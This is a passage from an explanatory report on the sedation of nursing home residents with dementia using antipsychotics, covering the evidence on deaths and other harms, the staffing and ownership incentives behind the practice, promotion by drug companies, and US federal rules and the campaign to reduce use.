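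Researchers can correct for this if they know who was ill. Mok's team adjusted for many recorded illnesses, but the records did not include the reason for each prescription, or how agitated or frail the person was. To test for hidden differences, they compared how often users and non-users had appendicitis or gallbladder inflammation, which antipsychotics should not cause. Current users were no more likely than non-users to have these conditions, but past users were, which the researchers could not explain. The result for current users is only partly reassuring, because only 19 users had either condition in the first 180 days, and frailty could raise the risk of pneumonia without affecting the appendix.

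Fractures are particularly hard to interpret. Mok and colleagues cite a study in which older people had even more falls and fractures in the 14 days before they started an antipsychotic than after. Whatever was making them fall may also have led to the prescription.

Randomised trials avoid the problem because chance decides who gets the drug. In the example, a coin toss would put about 100 of the ill residents in each group, even if nobody had noticed they were ill, and the death rates would be about equal. This is why the FDA's 17 trials matter more than cohorts many times their size. Chance can still leave small groups unbalanced, which is another reason for caution about DART-AD.

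The cohort studies' findings on mortality vary widely. Thant, Zenker and colleagues (2026) pooled them in *The consequences of antipsychotic medication use for people living with dementia* and found that users died at 1.32 times the rate of non-users (95% confidence interval 1.12 to 1.56). Some studies found no clear difference, and one from Taiwan found that users died a third less often. Almost all the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Bias can make a drug look safer than it is, for instance if doctors avoid giving it to their frailest patients. Thant and colleagues rate their certainty about the mortality finding as high, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that the studies can't establish cause. The trials are stronger evidence that the drugs increase the risk of death.

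The same caution applies to evidence that stopping the drugs helps. Krol (2026), in *Stopping antipsychotics in patients with dementia reduces risk of fracture and delirium*, reports on a study of 24,822 people in the UK who had taken the drugs long-term. Those who stopped had fewer fractures and fewer hospital admissions for delirium. Stopping may have caused the difference, but the evidence comes from patient records, and doctors may be more willing to stop the drugs in people who are already doing well.

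### Whether one warning fits every drug

Some advocacy groups and drug companies want the FDA to apply the boxed warning drug by drug. Congress told the agency to review the data and hold a public workshop, according to the Alliance for Aging Research, which campaigned for this. At the workshop in December 2024, the Alliance's president argued that the warning adds to the stigma of these symptoms and discourages doctors from prescribing even approved treatments. Her statement, *Three Reasons for Urging FDA Reanalysis of Boxed Warnings on Antipsychotics* (2024), also calls the current wording overly confusing. She has a point about the wording, since brexpiprazole's label has to warn about deaths in dementia and also explain that the drug is approved for agitation in Alzheimer's disease but not for dementia-related psychosis without such agitation.

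Project PAUSE (2025), a coalition that the Alliance helps to run, adds that doctors who fear the warning may leave patients untreated or choose older drugs with risks of their own. This may well happen, but a warning about death is supposed to make doctors somewhat reluctant to prescribe.

The drugs may differ in their risks. In Mok's cohort, people on quetiapine had fewer strokes and less pneumonia than people on risperidone, and people on haloperidol had two and a half times as much pneumonia as people on quetiapine. However, doctors often prescribe quetiapine at low doses, and the records contained little information about dose, so dose may explain some of these differences. Schneider's meta-analysis found no evidence that the risk of death differed between the drugs it covered, although it was too small to exclude a difference.

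Showing that a new drug is safe is even harder. A trial would need about 3,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in death rates the FDA found, 4.5% against 2.6%. The three pooled brexpiprazole trials had 1,028, too few to show whether brexpiprazole carries the risk.

The Alliance's president also cited a 2013 study in which symptoms predicted nursing home admission and death but antipsychotic use did not. This appears to be a study of 957 patients that Thant's team rated only fair in quality. It was observational, with doctors choosing each patient's treatment, so it can't outweigh 17 randomised trials.

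The FDA had begun to reconsider its black box warning on antipsychotics, according to Citeline's *US FDA In ‘First Stages’ Of Reconsidering Black Box For Antipsychotics*. No decision seems to have followed. HealthDay's *Drugs Are Widely Used To Sedate Dementia Patients* (2026) reports that the agency still required the warning in October 2026.

### Harms that look like calm

Pneumonia and fractures at least send a resident to hospital, where somebody may ask about her medicines. Other harms make her easier to look after, so staff may mistake them for signs that the drug is working.

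Drowsiness is the most common of these effects, and it may itself be dangerous. Schneider suggested that sedation might explain some of the deaths, since old people who lie down for long periods are prone to pneumonia and to blood clots that can travel to the lungs. Nobody has shown this, though it fits the causes of death in the FDA's trials.

Residents may also withdraw from other people. The Pharmaceutical Journal warns that antipsychotics can deprive people of quality of life and opportunities for social contact, and patients on olanzapine became more withdrawn in the CATIE-AD trial. Thant and colleagues found two studies of quality of life, which showed no clear link with antipsychotics in either direction, but neither study was strong.

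Antipsychotics can make residents stiff and slow, which can look like an end to wandering. In a 2009 report for England's Department of Health, the psychiatrist Sube Banerjee estimated that treating 1,000 people with the drugs for about 12 weeks would give 58 to 94 of them a disturbed gait. Staff would record fewer attempts to leave the building, but the resident loses muscle from sitting and may fall when he gets up. Thant and colleagues describe a European trial of people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease in which those taking antipsychotics fell about 1.7 times as often as those who were not.

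The drugs may also speed up mental decline, but the evidence conflicts. A later analysis of CATIE-AD found that patients on antipsychotics declined faster than those on placebo. However, *A randomised, blinded, placebo-controlled trial in dementia patients continuing or stopping neuroleptics*, the first report of DART-AD, by Ballard, Lana and colleagues, found no clear difference after six months between people who continued the drugs and people who stopped. Even if the effect is real, families would struggle to notice it, because they expect someone with dementia to get worse.

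Sedation can also hide an illness. Marjorie Tingley, an 85-year-old with dementia, hit, kicked or elbowed aides on at least ten days in one month at a senior living community in Michigan. The community wanted permission to sedate her. Her sons asked for a urine test first, saying an infection had made her agitated before. Staff collected a sample but went more than a week without making sure a laboratory tested it, according to Money Talks News' *1 in 4 Medicare Patients With Dementia Get Risky Drugs*. Hospital doctors later confirmed an infection and gave her antibiotics. A drug that stopped her hitting might also have kept anyone from looking for the cause. The sons have sued the community, which denies their allegations.

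### Banerjee's estimate for England

Banerjee's report also tried to add up the benefits and harms across the country. He estimated that 180,000 people with dementia were taking antipsychotics and worked out what would happen to them in a year:

| Outcome | Assumed share of those treated | People |
|---|---|---|
| Some benefit | up to 20% | up to 36,000 |
| Extra strokes and similar events, about half of them severe | 0.9% | 1,620 |
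| Extra deaths | 1% | 1,800 |

A report concluded that up to two thirds of prescriptions of these drugs to people with dementia were unnecessary, according to King's College London. Prescribing in England fell in the years after the report.

Banerjee's result depends on his assumptions. He started from a rough estimate that up to a quarter of people with dementia took these drugs. He then applied risks from trials of about 12 weeks to everyone on the drugs, as if each person went through one such trial a year. People who take a drug all year may run a higher risk than that, while those who have already taken it for years have survived the most dangerous weeks. The assumed death rate affects the result most. If he had used the FDA's difference of 1.9 percentage points instead of 1%, he would have estimated about 3,400 deaths.

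By Banerjee's figures, the drugs helped at most 20 people for each person they killed. A family might accept that risk for a man who is terrified all day and whom nothing else has helped. But in the trials behind the 20% figure, people counted as helped if their behaviour scores improved, so some of the 36,000 may only have been sleepier.

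## Why institutions chose quiet

A resident who takes an antipsychotic bears most of the risk, while much of the benefit of her silence goes to the people who request the drug, prescribe it and give it to her. Probably few of them mean her harm. But comforting a distressed person takes staff time, which the home has to pay for, and giving her a tablet takes almost none.

### Who gains and who pays

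Suppose a woman in a nursing home shouts for half an hour every evening unless an aide sits with her, which takes about 15 hours of the aide's time a month. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, pays for about 60% of the days that residents spend in nursing homes. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021, revised 2023) puts Medicaid's rate at about $209 a day and notes that it does not depend on the quality of care. The home therefore receives the same money whether or not anyone sits with her. Nursing staff already account for about half of a home's operating costs, and reported profit margins are usually in the low single digits.

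A sedating tablet adds perhaps a minute to a medicine round the nurse is already doing. The home seldom pays for the tablet, because Medicare's drug benefit covers most long-stay residents. The home does pay during a short stay after hospital, when Medicare's daily rate includes medicines. If a resident gets pneumonia after taking the tablet, Medicare pays most of the hospital bill.

| | An aide sits with her | She takes a sedating drug |
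|---|---|---|
| Staff time | About 15 hours a month, at the home's expense | About half an hour a month, at the home's expense |
| Cost of the drug | None | Usually falls on Medicare |
| Staff and neighbours | Get a quiet evening | Get a quiet evening |
| Her distress | Probably eases | May continue unseen |
| Added risk of pneumonia, falls and death | None | Falls on her |

When a nursing home sedates an agitated woman with dementia, everyone around her benefits. The aide can help another resident to bed, and the woman's roommate can sleep. A doctor who agrees to the prescription over the phone finishes the call in two minutes, while one who refuses may have to drive over and examine her. The owner can run the evening shift with fewer staff. None of them has to decide that her comfort matters less than theirs, because each can believe that she is calmer.

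Sedation may save less staff time than it appears to. A drowsy resident needs more help to eat, walk and use the toilet, and one who breaks a hip needs much more. In the CATIE-AD trial, none of the drugs reduced the time caregivers spent on care. Most of those patients lived at home, so the result may not apply to a nursing home, where one person's shouting can disrupt a whole corridor. A drug can save an hour one evening and create more than an hour of extra work later, but a nurse who is alone on the floor that evening will probably care more about the hour saved.

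### What staff told inspectors

In inspection reports that HHS OIG reviewed, a director of nursing said the first approach was always a drug. "Medication is fastest and easiest," the director said, because the alternatives take more work. A psychiatrist told an inspector that the medications were more for the staff's benefit. One home's reasons for giving the drugs included quietening a resident who was signalling that they needed the bathroom.

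Another psychiatrist described a resident with dementia who received a monthly antipsychotic injection. The psychiatrist said that staff did not have the "man power" to deal with the man's behaviour and that he "would do fine without the medication." Each injection works for weeks, so he could not refuse the drug each day as he might have refused a tablet.

These people had every reason to make themselves look better, so their admissions are credible. But the 40 inspections are not a representative sample, so they can't show how many homes use drugs to make up for missing staff. Finding that out would take data on many more homes.

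### Drugs in place of labour

Heavy antipsychotic use is much older than the current staff shortage. *A study of antipsychotic drug use in nursing homes* (Ray, Federspiel and Schaffner, 1980) examined 384,326 prescriptions for 5,902 Medicaid patients who had each spent a full year in one of 173 Tennessee nursing homes. It found that 43% of the patients had received an antipsychotic, and 9% had received at least a year's worth of daily doses.

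Prescribing was concentrated among relatively few doctors. Of the 1,580 physicians who looked after these patients, 42% prescribed any antipsychotics, and those with ten or more nursing home patients prescribed 81% of the total. These doctors must have looked after a large share of the residents, which would explain at least some of the 81%. They may also have prescribed more freely because they had little time for each patient. Ray and colleagues judged that their evidence suggested misuse, but they couldn't tell from prescriptions why doctors had written them.

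In 1986 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, suggested that understaffed nursing homes might be using antipsychotics as a substitute for nurses. Economists can test this by checking whether homes use more drugs when wages rise, since businesses tend to use more of a substitute when what it replaces becomes more expensive.

Cawley, Grabowski and Hirth (2006) looked for this pattern in nearly every nursing home in the United States from 1991 to 2000. Their main difficulty was random errors in the wage data, which make a real relationship look weaker than it is. They dealt with this by using instrumental variables, which meant studying only the part of the wage differences predicted by something related to true wages but not to the errors. They found that homes with higher wages used more psychoactive drugs and had lower quality of care.

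A follow-up study by Grabowski, Bowblis and Lucas (2011) found that a 10% rise in wages increased inappropriate antipsychotic use among residents with dementia by 1.1% to 3.5% and reduced the use of physical restraints, such as belts that hold a resident in a chair, by roughly 26% to 28%. Restraints take up labour, because staff have to fasten them, check on the resident and release her. The opposite changes suggest that homes were using drugs to save labour. If higher wages had simply made all care worse, homes would probably have used more of both drugs and restraints.

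The effect on antipsychotics is small, though. If the percentages are relative increases, a home with 20 such residents on the drugs would put fewer than one more on them when wages rose by 10%. Wage differences can explain only a little of why so many residents take antipsychotics.

Higher pay can also protect residents. In *Worker earnings service quality and firm profitability*, Ruffini (2020) studied minimum wage increases in nursing homes and estimated that a 10% increase would prevent at least 15,000 deaths. Inspection violations also fell by 1% to 2%. Homes recovered the cost by attracting residents who could pay more and charging them higher prices. Both sets of findings can be true, because a higher wage makes an hour of care more expensive, which gives a home a reason to buy fewer hours, but it may also encourage experienced aides to stay, and aides who have cared for the same resident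 for years know what frightens her.

### What more staff would achieve

The University of Missouri's *Off-label use of antipsychotics higher in nursing homes* (2018) reports that Missouri homes with more registered nurses used fewer antipsychotics. NYU Rory Meyers College of Nursing's *Understaffed nursing homes in disadvantaged neighborhoods more likely to overuse antipsychotics* (2024) reports that homes in poor areas were more likely to overmedicate residents, especially if they were also short of staff. Neither finding establishes cause, because bad management could lead a home both to lose nurses and to overuse drugs.

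In *First, Do No Harm*, Lim, Moon and Park tried to isolate the effect of staffing on antipsychotic use. They obtained federal data through a freedom of information request because the published figures leave out residents with certain diagnoses. On average, 20% of residents were taking the drugs. In *The Hidden Cost of Staffing Shortages in Nursing Homes*, their summary for general readers, they report that an extra 15 minutes of nursing per resident per day led to about 1.5 fewer residents per home on antipsychotics. The effect was stronger in urban and for-profit homes. They used two separate methods and argue that both show staffing affects drug use rather than merely correlating with it.

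Their results also show why a manager might prefer the drugs. The figures imply an average home of about 80 residents, 16 of them on antipsychotics. Giving each resident an extra 15 minutes a day would take 20 hours of work daily, or about 7,300 hours a year, and would reduce the number of residents on antipsychotics by 1.5. No home would hire staff on that scale for that reason alone. A fair account would also include the other work those staff would do, such as answering call lights, helping people eat and noticing infections. But the home would pay their wages, while much of the benefit would go to residents.

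Moon and colleagues estimate that stricter federal staffing rules would have taken 24,000 residents off antipsychotics, nearly a tenth of those who receive them. A Texas federal court struck the rules down in April 2025. Even if the estimate is right, most recipients would have stayed on the drugs, so understaffing is one cause among several.

Lim and colleagues call the practice unethical, and Moon and colleagues describe it as a hidden form of abuse, but the data don't establish either claim. If more nurses lead to fewer prescriptions, the reason may be that homes with too few nurses had been sedating people for convenience. Additional nurses may also find more sources of pain, such as a sore hip, or have time to remind the doctor that a dose is due for review. The resident is equally drugged in each case, but only in the first did someone decide to put the staff's convenience ahead of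 her.

### Private-equity owners

If financial incentives lead nursing homes to sedate residents, homes whose owners have a stronger interest in quick profit should sedate more. Private-equity firms buy companies, mostly with borrowed money, and usually sell them within three to seven years. Their fund managers typically keep 20% of the profit. *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?* (2021), the first version of the study by Gupta and colleagues, followed 1,674 nursing homes that private-equity firms bought in 128 deals.

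Homes admitted healthier patients after a private-equity purchase, so simply comparing outcomes before and after would mislead. Gupta's team instead used the fact that people tend to go to a home near where they live. Whether the nearest home belongs to a private-equity firm should have little to do with how ill someone is, so distance partly randomizes who goes to one. Using this method, the team estimated that going to a private-equity home raised a patient's probability of taking an antipsychotic by 50%. In the version published in 2024, it also raised the risk of death by 11%.

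The antipsychotic figure needs more caution than the one for deaths. It comes from the 2021 working paper, which had not been peer-reviewed. The 2023 revision measures patients' well-being by mobility, pressure ulcers and pain instead. The study covers short-stay Medicare patients, most of whom were recovering from a hospital stay, so long-stay residents with dementia may have fared differently. Gupta's team cite an Ohio study of long-stay residents that found little evidence of worse care after private-equity purchases, though it covered only five chains.

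Nursing assistants' hours fell by 3% after a purchase, which is too little to explain most of the 50% increase in antipsychotic use. Gupta and colleagues suggest that homes may have used the drugs partly to make up for lost staff. But even if assistants had been giving each resident three hours a day, 3% is only about five minutes. On Moon's estimate, losing five minutes would put about half an extra resident per home on the drugs, an increase of around 3%. If the 50% increase is real, something else must have changed, such as how managers ran the homes or which doctors they used.

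The study weakens the common excuse that homes can't afford to hire more staff. After being bought, homes spent more on fees to their new owners, rent for buildings they had previously owned, and interest, which rose by over 200%. Their reported profits did not change. A home that reported a margin of 1% or 2% may therefore have had money for more aides but spent it on these payments instead.

### How drug companies sold quiet

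Companies that made sedating drugs had their own reasons to encourage their use, and the US Justice Department has described in court cases how some of them did so. In the case that Eli Lilly settled in 2009, the department said Lilly's nursing home sales force promoted Zyprexa with the slogan "5 at 5", meaning that 5 milligrams at five in the afternoon was supposed to help residents sleep. Many people with dementia become more restless towards evening, when homes also tend to have fewer staff. The slogan made a selling point of drowsiness, which is a side effect when doctors prescribe Zyprexa for schizophrenia. Lilly pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour for promoting the drug for dementia, and settled the government's civil claims without admitting them.

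Federal rules require a pharmacist to review each nursing home resident's medicines every month, partly to catch drugs the resident doesn't need. Omnicare, the largest pharmacy company serving nursing homes, supplied many of these pharmacists. In a 2010 complaint, the Justice Department alleged that Johnson & Johnson, which made Risperdal, had paid Omnicare tens of millions of dollars in kickbacks, under names such as rebates and grants, so that its pharmacists would recommend Risperdal and other products. If this is true, the person who was supposed to question the prescription worked for a company with a financial interest in it. Johnson & Johnson denied the claims but settled them in 2013, as part of an agreement worth more than $2.2 billion.

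Abbott's product was Depakote, an epilepsy drug that doctors also use for mania. It is not an antipsychotic, and Abbott's sales representatives told nursing homes they could use it to control agitation without the paperwork federal rules require for antipsychotics. Abbott promoted the drug this way from 1998 to 2006, although it stopped a trial in people with dementia in 1999 because of side effects that included drowsiness. The company pleaded guilty in 2012 and agreed to pay $1.5 billion.

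These companies did not create the demand, since doctors in Tennessee were giving antipsychotics to 43% of the residents in Ray's study long before Zyprexa or Risperdal existed. The companies probably affected which drug a home chose and made doctors more comfortable prescribing it. They also gave nurses who wanted a quieter evening a medical-sounding reason to ask for the drug.

### Why mistakes went uncorrected

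Normally, when a treatment fails, the patient complains and somebody changes it. But a sedated resident complains less, and everyone around her can take this as proof that the drug works. The aide tells the nurse that evenings have improved, the nurse tells the doctor, and the doctor renews the prescription.

Her family is the next most likely to complain. But relatives who don't know about the drug can't object to it, and Bobby Tweed's family allege that nobody told them. Relatives who do know may attribute her sleepiness to the dementia. Even an unhappy family will find it hard to move a frail, confused person to another home. Gupta and colleagues note that in earlier research, published quality scores had little or no effect on which homes people choose, so a home that sedates its residents may not lose business.

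HHS OIG describes failures by health professionals too. One pharmacist reviewed a resident's medicines six times without pointing out that nothing in the resident's condition justified an antipsychotic, and the home stopped the drug only after an inspection. At another home, a pharmacist recommended a lower dose five times over about a year and a half. The resident's doctor, who was also the medical director responsible for the quality of the home's medical care, ignored the recommendations. CMS has no specific rule requiring a pharmacist to follow up when a doctor does not reply.

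Some of the failures look more like confusion than self-interest. At one home, the medical director and the pharmacist both wrongly thought the psychiatrist was tracking dose reductions. A home in Utah kept giving a man his antipsychotic several times a day for weeks after the medical director had ordered staff to stop it. One psychiatrist did not know that the drugs carried a boxed warning about deaths in people with dementia. Incentives don't explain these cases well, except that a home has little reason to look for mistakes that keep its residents quiet.

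Nine states began to require dementia training for nursing home staff between 2011 and 2019. *The Impact of State Dementia Training Requirements for Nursing Homes* found that the requirements were associated with a fall of 0.59 percentage points in antipsychotic use, or about half a person in a home of 100 residents. Such a small fall suggests that ignorance was not the main problem, although the training may have been poor. Staff also need enough time to apply what they know.

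### The Tingley case

Marjorie Tingley's family knew about the drugs and objected. Vista Grande Villa, the Michigan senior living community that wanted permission to sedate her, was charging her $9,150 a month for a place in its memory care unit for people with dementia. Because it was an assisted living facility, it was subject to state rules rather than the federal rules for nursing homes.

Her behavior was a real problem for the staff. According to Vista Grande's records from December 2024, besides the blows already described, she pushed an aide who was helping her in the bathroom, and the aide almost fell. She also went into another resident's room and took a walker. Two of her sons, David and Mark, who held power of attorney, worried about side effects, but over the following weeks they sometimes agreed to medication and sometimes resisted it, according to a KFF Health News report that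 HealthDay republished.

Administrators at Vista Grande began calling 911 after altercations involving a resident with Alzheimer's disease. The facility sent her to a hospital emergency room eight times in five weeks, according to a KFF Health News report based on her medical records. In mid-December, hospital doctors decided that she did not need involuntary psychiatric admission and treated the infection her sons had suspected. After the fourth trip, Vista Grande gave her 30 days' notice to leave. An administrator told an ambulance crew, "I want her out of here," according to one entry in the records. After the eighth trip, Vista Grande refused to take her back. Her family moved her to another facility, where she died of Alzheimer's in January 2025.

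Her sons allege in their lawsuit that the hospital trips were retaliation for their refusal to authorise the drugs. "It's a lot easier to take care of someone who's just out of it," David Tingley told KFF Health News. Vista Grande denies all the allegations. It called the drugs "routine medication" in a legal filing, and said it sent her to hospital because the family would not let staff treat her on site. It also says the trips were necessary to protect its residents and workers. A judge has dismissed the sons' negligence claim on legal grounds. Unless the two sides settle, the claims of wrongful eviction and emotional distress will go to trial in 2027.

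The known facts fit either account. A facility might have called an ambulance after every incident to punish the family, or because it feared for its aides and had no treatment it was allowed to give. Vista Grande did ask for consent, which is more than some nursing homes have done, but it took more than a week to get her urine tested, even though an infection was the most obvious thing to rule out. Vista Grande was a nonprofit at the time and had no investors to satisfy, so the pressure to sedate her could have come from tired and frightened staff.

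The family's right to refuse the drug was also less secure than it sounds. If they refused, Vista Grande could decline to keep their mother, and few families can find another place within 30 days for a woman who hits people.

### The institutions' defence

Nursing homes are responsible for everyone who lives and works in them. KFF Health News' *Violence Repeatedly Erupts at Dementia Care Facilities Despite Warnings, Inspections Show* cites a study of ten New York nursing homes in which researchers estimated that one in five residents had an altercation with another resident within a month. Residents have attacked one another with canes, a mop stick and wheelchair footrests. A frail woman whose neighbour comes into her room at night and shoves her has as much right to safety as he has to be free of unnecessary drugs.

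Inspectors also penalise homes that don't protect residents from abuse by other residents. CMS has faulted nursing homes for this at least 700 times since the start of 2024. A director of nursing may reasonably feel that leaving an aggressive man unsedated will get the home into more trouble than sedating him would.

KFF Health News describes a case that shows both the danger and how hard it is to say that a drug was the answer. A 77-year-old man with dementia in a California home could not tolerate noise. Staff changed his room eight times in four months, and the last move put him with a 92-year-old whose dementia made him moan and yell. The older man died two days after a beating in their room. Prosecutors have charged the younger man, who pleaded not guilty to the original assault charge, and the company that owns the home denies negligence. A sedative might have prevented the death, but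 so might giving the younger man his own room, or at least a quieter roommate.

Safety is a good reason to medicate violent residents when staff have already tried other approaches. Lauren Gerlach, a geriatric psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, told KFF Health News that non-drug approaches work better for aggression but that some patients' behaviour is so severe they will need medication. But safety does not justify the drugs given to a contented woman with dolls or to a man who stayed quietly in his room.

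Aides have the strongest claim to sympathy. They earn little, residents hit them more than other staff, and an aide with a dozen residents to put to bed can't spend half an hour with each. She didn't set the staffing level, and she can't write a prescription. The owners and the state and federal officials who decide what Medicaid pays could change her workload, but most of them never hear the residents shouting.

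Many prescribers, too, believed they were treating an illness. Dementia does cause delusions and terror, and psychiatrists had long used these drugs for both. Until 2005 the newer antipsychotics carried no warning about deaths in people with dementia, and sales representatives were recommending them. Doctors also saw patients improve after starting a drug, though many would have improved on a placebo. The belief was reasonable for a while but became harder to defend as the evidence on deaths accumulated. Doctors who relied on nurses' reports, however, would have kept hearing that their patients were doing well.

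## Federal rules and the campaign to reduce antipsychotic use

Few people inside a nursing home had a strong reason to question a drug that kept a resident quiet, so most of the pressure to stop had to come from outside. In the United States, this pressure came first from a 1987 law and later from a federal campaign that began in 2012. The share of long-stay residents that homes report giving antipsychotics has fallen by about 40% since 2011, but it is less clear how much of that fall the campaign caused.

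### The 1987 Act

In 1987 a congressional committee reported that homes were using psychotropic drugs "for the convenience of nursing facility staffs", in a passage quoted by Justice in Aging, a legal advocacy group. Congress passed the Nursing Home Reform Act the same year. The Act bans restraint for discipline or convenience, whether the home uses a belt or a drug. Federal regulations and CMS guidance add more practical duties, which HHS OIG summarises. For antipsychotics, the main requirements are now these:

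- The record must give a clinical reason for the drug, based on an assessment of the resident and consistent with the manufacturer's recommendations or clinical guidelines.
- The home must try gradual dose reductions and non-drug care, with the aim of stopping the drug, unless there is a clinical reason not to.
- A pharmacist must review the resident's medicines at least monthly and report any problem. The doctor must then act on the recommendation or record a reason for disagreeing.

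When a resident starts haloperidol during a bad week, a pharmacist should ask within a month whether she needs it, and a doctor should eventually try a lower dose. If pharmacists and doctors always did this, a mistaken prescription would not last long.

Under the Act, state inspectors periodically visit each home on behalf of the federal government to check that it complies, and they can cite it for violations. Homes must also regularly submit a standard assessment of every resident's health, behaviour and treatment, called the Minimum Data Set. CMS later used these assessments to calculate its antipsychotic measure.

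*National Partnership to Improve Dementia Care in Nursing Homes Campaign* (Crystal, Jarrín and colleagues, 2020) reports that antipsychotic use fell after the Act. It rose again in the late 1990s and the 2000s, as newer drugs that doctors thought were safer replaced the older ones. Before the FDA first warned about deaths, in 2005, estimates of the share of residents on antipsychotics ranged from 24% to 32%. Crystal and colleagues conclude that the warnings had only a limited effect on prescribing.

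The use of physical restraints, by contrast, fell from 41% of residents in the early 1990s to fewer than 3% by the time of Crystal's study, under the same law and inspections. An inspector can see a belt from the doorway but has to read the records and talk to staff to find out why a resident is on risperidone. Companies were also promoting new and apparently safer antipsychotics, while physical restraints had no comparable promotion. The wage study by Grabowski and colleagues suggests that some homes may even have replaced belts with drugs.

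### The Inspector General's 2011 report

A member of Congress asked the Inspector General how many elderly nursing home residents were receiving the newer antipsychotics and what Medicare was paying for them. The answer came in May 2011, in HHS OIG's *Medicare Atypical Antipsychotic Drug Claims for Elderly Nursing Home Residents*. In the first half of 2007, 304,983 of 2.1 million elderly residents had at least one Medicare claim for such a drug, according to Psychiatric News' *Misuse of Antipsychotics Widespread in Nursing Homes* (2011). That is about 14%, but it leaves out older drugs such as haloperidol. Reviewers then examined medical records for a sample of the claims:

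| Finding | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| The resident had dementia, the subject of the FDA's boxed warning | 88% |
| The use was off-label | 83% |
| Medicare should not have paid | 51% |
| The home broke CMS's standards on unnecessary drugs | 22% |

The 51%, worth $116 million, concerns billing, and the 22% is a better indicator of care. Medicare pays only for "medically accepted" uses. These include some off-label uses that recognised drug reference works support, so a claim could be off-label and still valid.

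Since 83% of the claims were off-label and 88% were for people with dementia, at least 71% were both. Yet 78% of the claims met CMS's standards on unnecessary drugs. A home could therefore follow the rules while giving a resident a drug that the FDA had not approved for her condition and had warned might kill her. This doesn't prove that the rules were too weak, because some of those residents may have been terrified or dangerous. But better compliance with the existing standards would have affected only the 22% of claims that didn't meet them.

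CMS agreed to assess whether its inspections protected residents adequately and to look for other ways to get homes to comply. It rejected a recommendation to make the reason for each prescription easier to find, because pharmacies don't have to include a diagnosis when they bill Medicare. HHS OIG replied that without diagnoses, CMS could not tell what the drugs were for unless someone reviewed the medical records. The recommendation stayed open until March 2024, when HHS OIG closed it as superseded.

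The Inspector General presented these findings to the Senate Special Committee on Aging in November 2011 (Levinson, 2011). CMS launched its campaign a few months later.

### The National Partnership

CMS ran the National Partnership with state agencies, nursing home associations and advocacy groups. Its first target was to reduce antipsychotic use among long-stay residents by 15% within a year, from 23.9% to about 20.3%. Reaching that target took 21 months. In September 2014 the campaign announced new goals, which AMDA's *Improving Dementia Care in Nursing Homes* welcomed on behalf of long-term care doctors. By May 2016 the homes' main trade association was claiming that half its members had reached a 30% reduction ahead of schedule, according to a press release cited by the Center for Medicare Advocacy. CMS's quality improvement contractors now work towards a 40% reduction.

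As part of the campaign, CMS distributed a training series called Hand in Hand and rewrote its guidance for inspectors in 2013. The following year it piloted special inspections of dementia care, which Texas, California and other states took up in 2015. CMS also began publishing each home's antipsychotic rate on its website in July 2012 and added the rate to the star ratings in early 2015.

Coalitions of state officials, care providers and professional groups did much of the practical work. Crystal's team interviewed their members in seven states. Texas picked out the 100 homes that used antipsychotics most and sent their medical directors certified letters. Maine identified the homes that had improved most and presented the results to legislators and the local press. In North Carolina, pharmacists helped change electronic records so that staff could quickly see which residents were on the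 drugs. Some states paid for training with fines collected from nursing homes.

Earlier research found that published scores hardly affect which home a family chooses, but the scores did affect the people who ran the homes and the state programmes. A Georgia respondent spoke of "the powerful motivator of shame". A Texan recalled everyone being disgusted that the state had ranked last in the country.

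Crystal and colleagues also interviewed 30 staff and 10 prescribing doctors at 14 nursing homes. Most had never heard of the National Partnership, though they generally supported its aim. One nurse described a man with dementia who kept urinating on the floor around her cart. Redirecting him and taking him to the toilet had not helped, so she bought motion-activated lights and stuck one to the commode beside his bed. He then began to use the commode. Another respondent guessed that half the nurses in her home would say they lacked the training to care for residents with dementia.

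### The official figures

According to CMS's data report *National Partnership to Improve Dementia Care in Nursing Homes*, the share of long-stay residents on antipsychotics fell from 23.9% in the last quarter of 2011 to 14.2% in the second quarter of 2025, a drop of 9.7 percentage points, or 40.6% of the starting level. Among roughly 1.1 million long-stay residents, the number in Crystal's data for 2016, that drop would mean more than 100,000 fewer people on the drugs at any one time.

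Almost all of the fall came in the first eight years:

| Period | Long-stay residents receiving an antipsychotic |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2011 | 23.9% |
| Second quarter of 2019 | 14.3% |
| 2021 | 14.5% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 14.2% |

For this measure, a long-stay resident is someone who has spent at least 101 days in the home, with no absence of 30 days or more. A resident counts as receiving an antipsychotic if staff gave them one in the seven days before an assessment. The measure leaves out anyone with a diagnosis of schizophrenia, Huntington's disease or Tourette's syndrome, for whom the drugs may be appropriate. It includes residents with bipolar disorder, although the FDA has approved several antipsychotics for that condition.

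The measure also includes residents without dementia, who are less likely to take antipsychotics, so it understates use among the people the campaign was meant to protect. Crystal and colleagues found that 16.2% of all residents the measure covers were on an antipsychotic in 2016, compared with 21.0% of those with dementia.

HHS OIG found that more than one in five residents were prescribed an antipsychotic in 2019, when CMS's figure was about 14%. CMS's figure was lower partly because it left out residents with the excluded diagnoses, and partly because some homes underreported the drugs or falsely recorded an excluded diagnosis. *Nursing homes underreport antipsychotic use but overreport diagnoses qualifying for appropriate use* covers both kinds of misreporting. CMS has since revised the calculation, so figures from 2026, such as the 17% that Knowable Magazine reported, are not comparable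 with the 14.2%.

### Whether the campaign caused the fall

Antipsychotic use fell after the campaign began, but it might have fallen anyway. Maust, Kim and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Association of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services’ National Partnership* using an interrupted time series, which compares the trends before and after a policy begins. They used Medicare records from 2009 to 2014 for 637,426 people in long-term care.

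Antipsychotic use was falling by about 0.53 percentage points a quarter before the campaign and by 0.29 points a quarter afterwards. This slowing was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.39 points a quarter). Over the 11 quarters from the spring of 2012 to the end of 2014, the slower rate amounts to a fall of about 3.2 points, compared with 5.8 at the earlier rate. Maust and colleagues concluded that the campaign did not accelerate the decline.

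The test assumes that antipsychotic use would have kept falling at the same pace without the campaign. At 0.53 points a quarter, use would have fallen from 21.3% of patients at the start of 2009 to zero in about ten years, which nobody expected. Doctors presumably stop the least necessary prescriptions first, which makes further reductions harder. The campaign may have sustained a decline that would otherwise have slowed, and this method would not detect that effect. The number of patients in the quarterly figures also more than doubled over the period, from 145,841 to 355,716, so part of the early decline may reflect a change in who was counted.

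Crystal's team found a different pattern in the assessments that homes submit, one that looks much more like the effect of a campaign. After the team adjusted for the characteristics of residents, homes and states, the odds that a resident was on an antipsychotic barely changed during 2011. Compared with the start of 2011, they were 9% lower by the end of 2012, 30% lower by the end of 2014 and 45% lower by the end of 2016.

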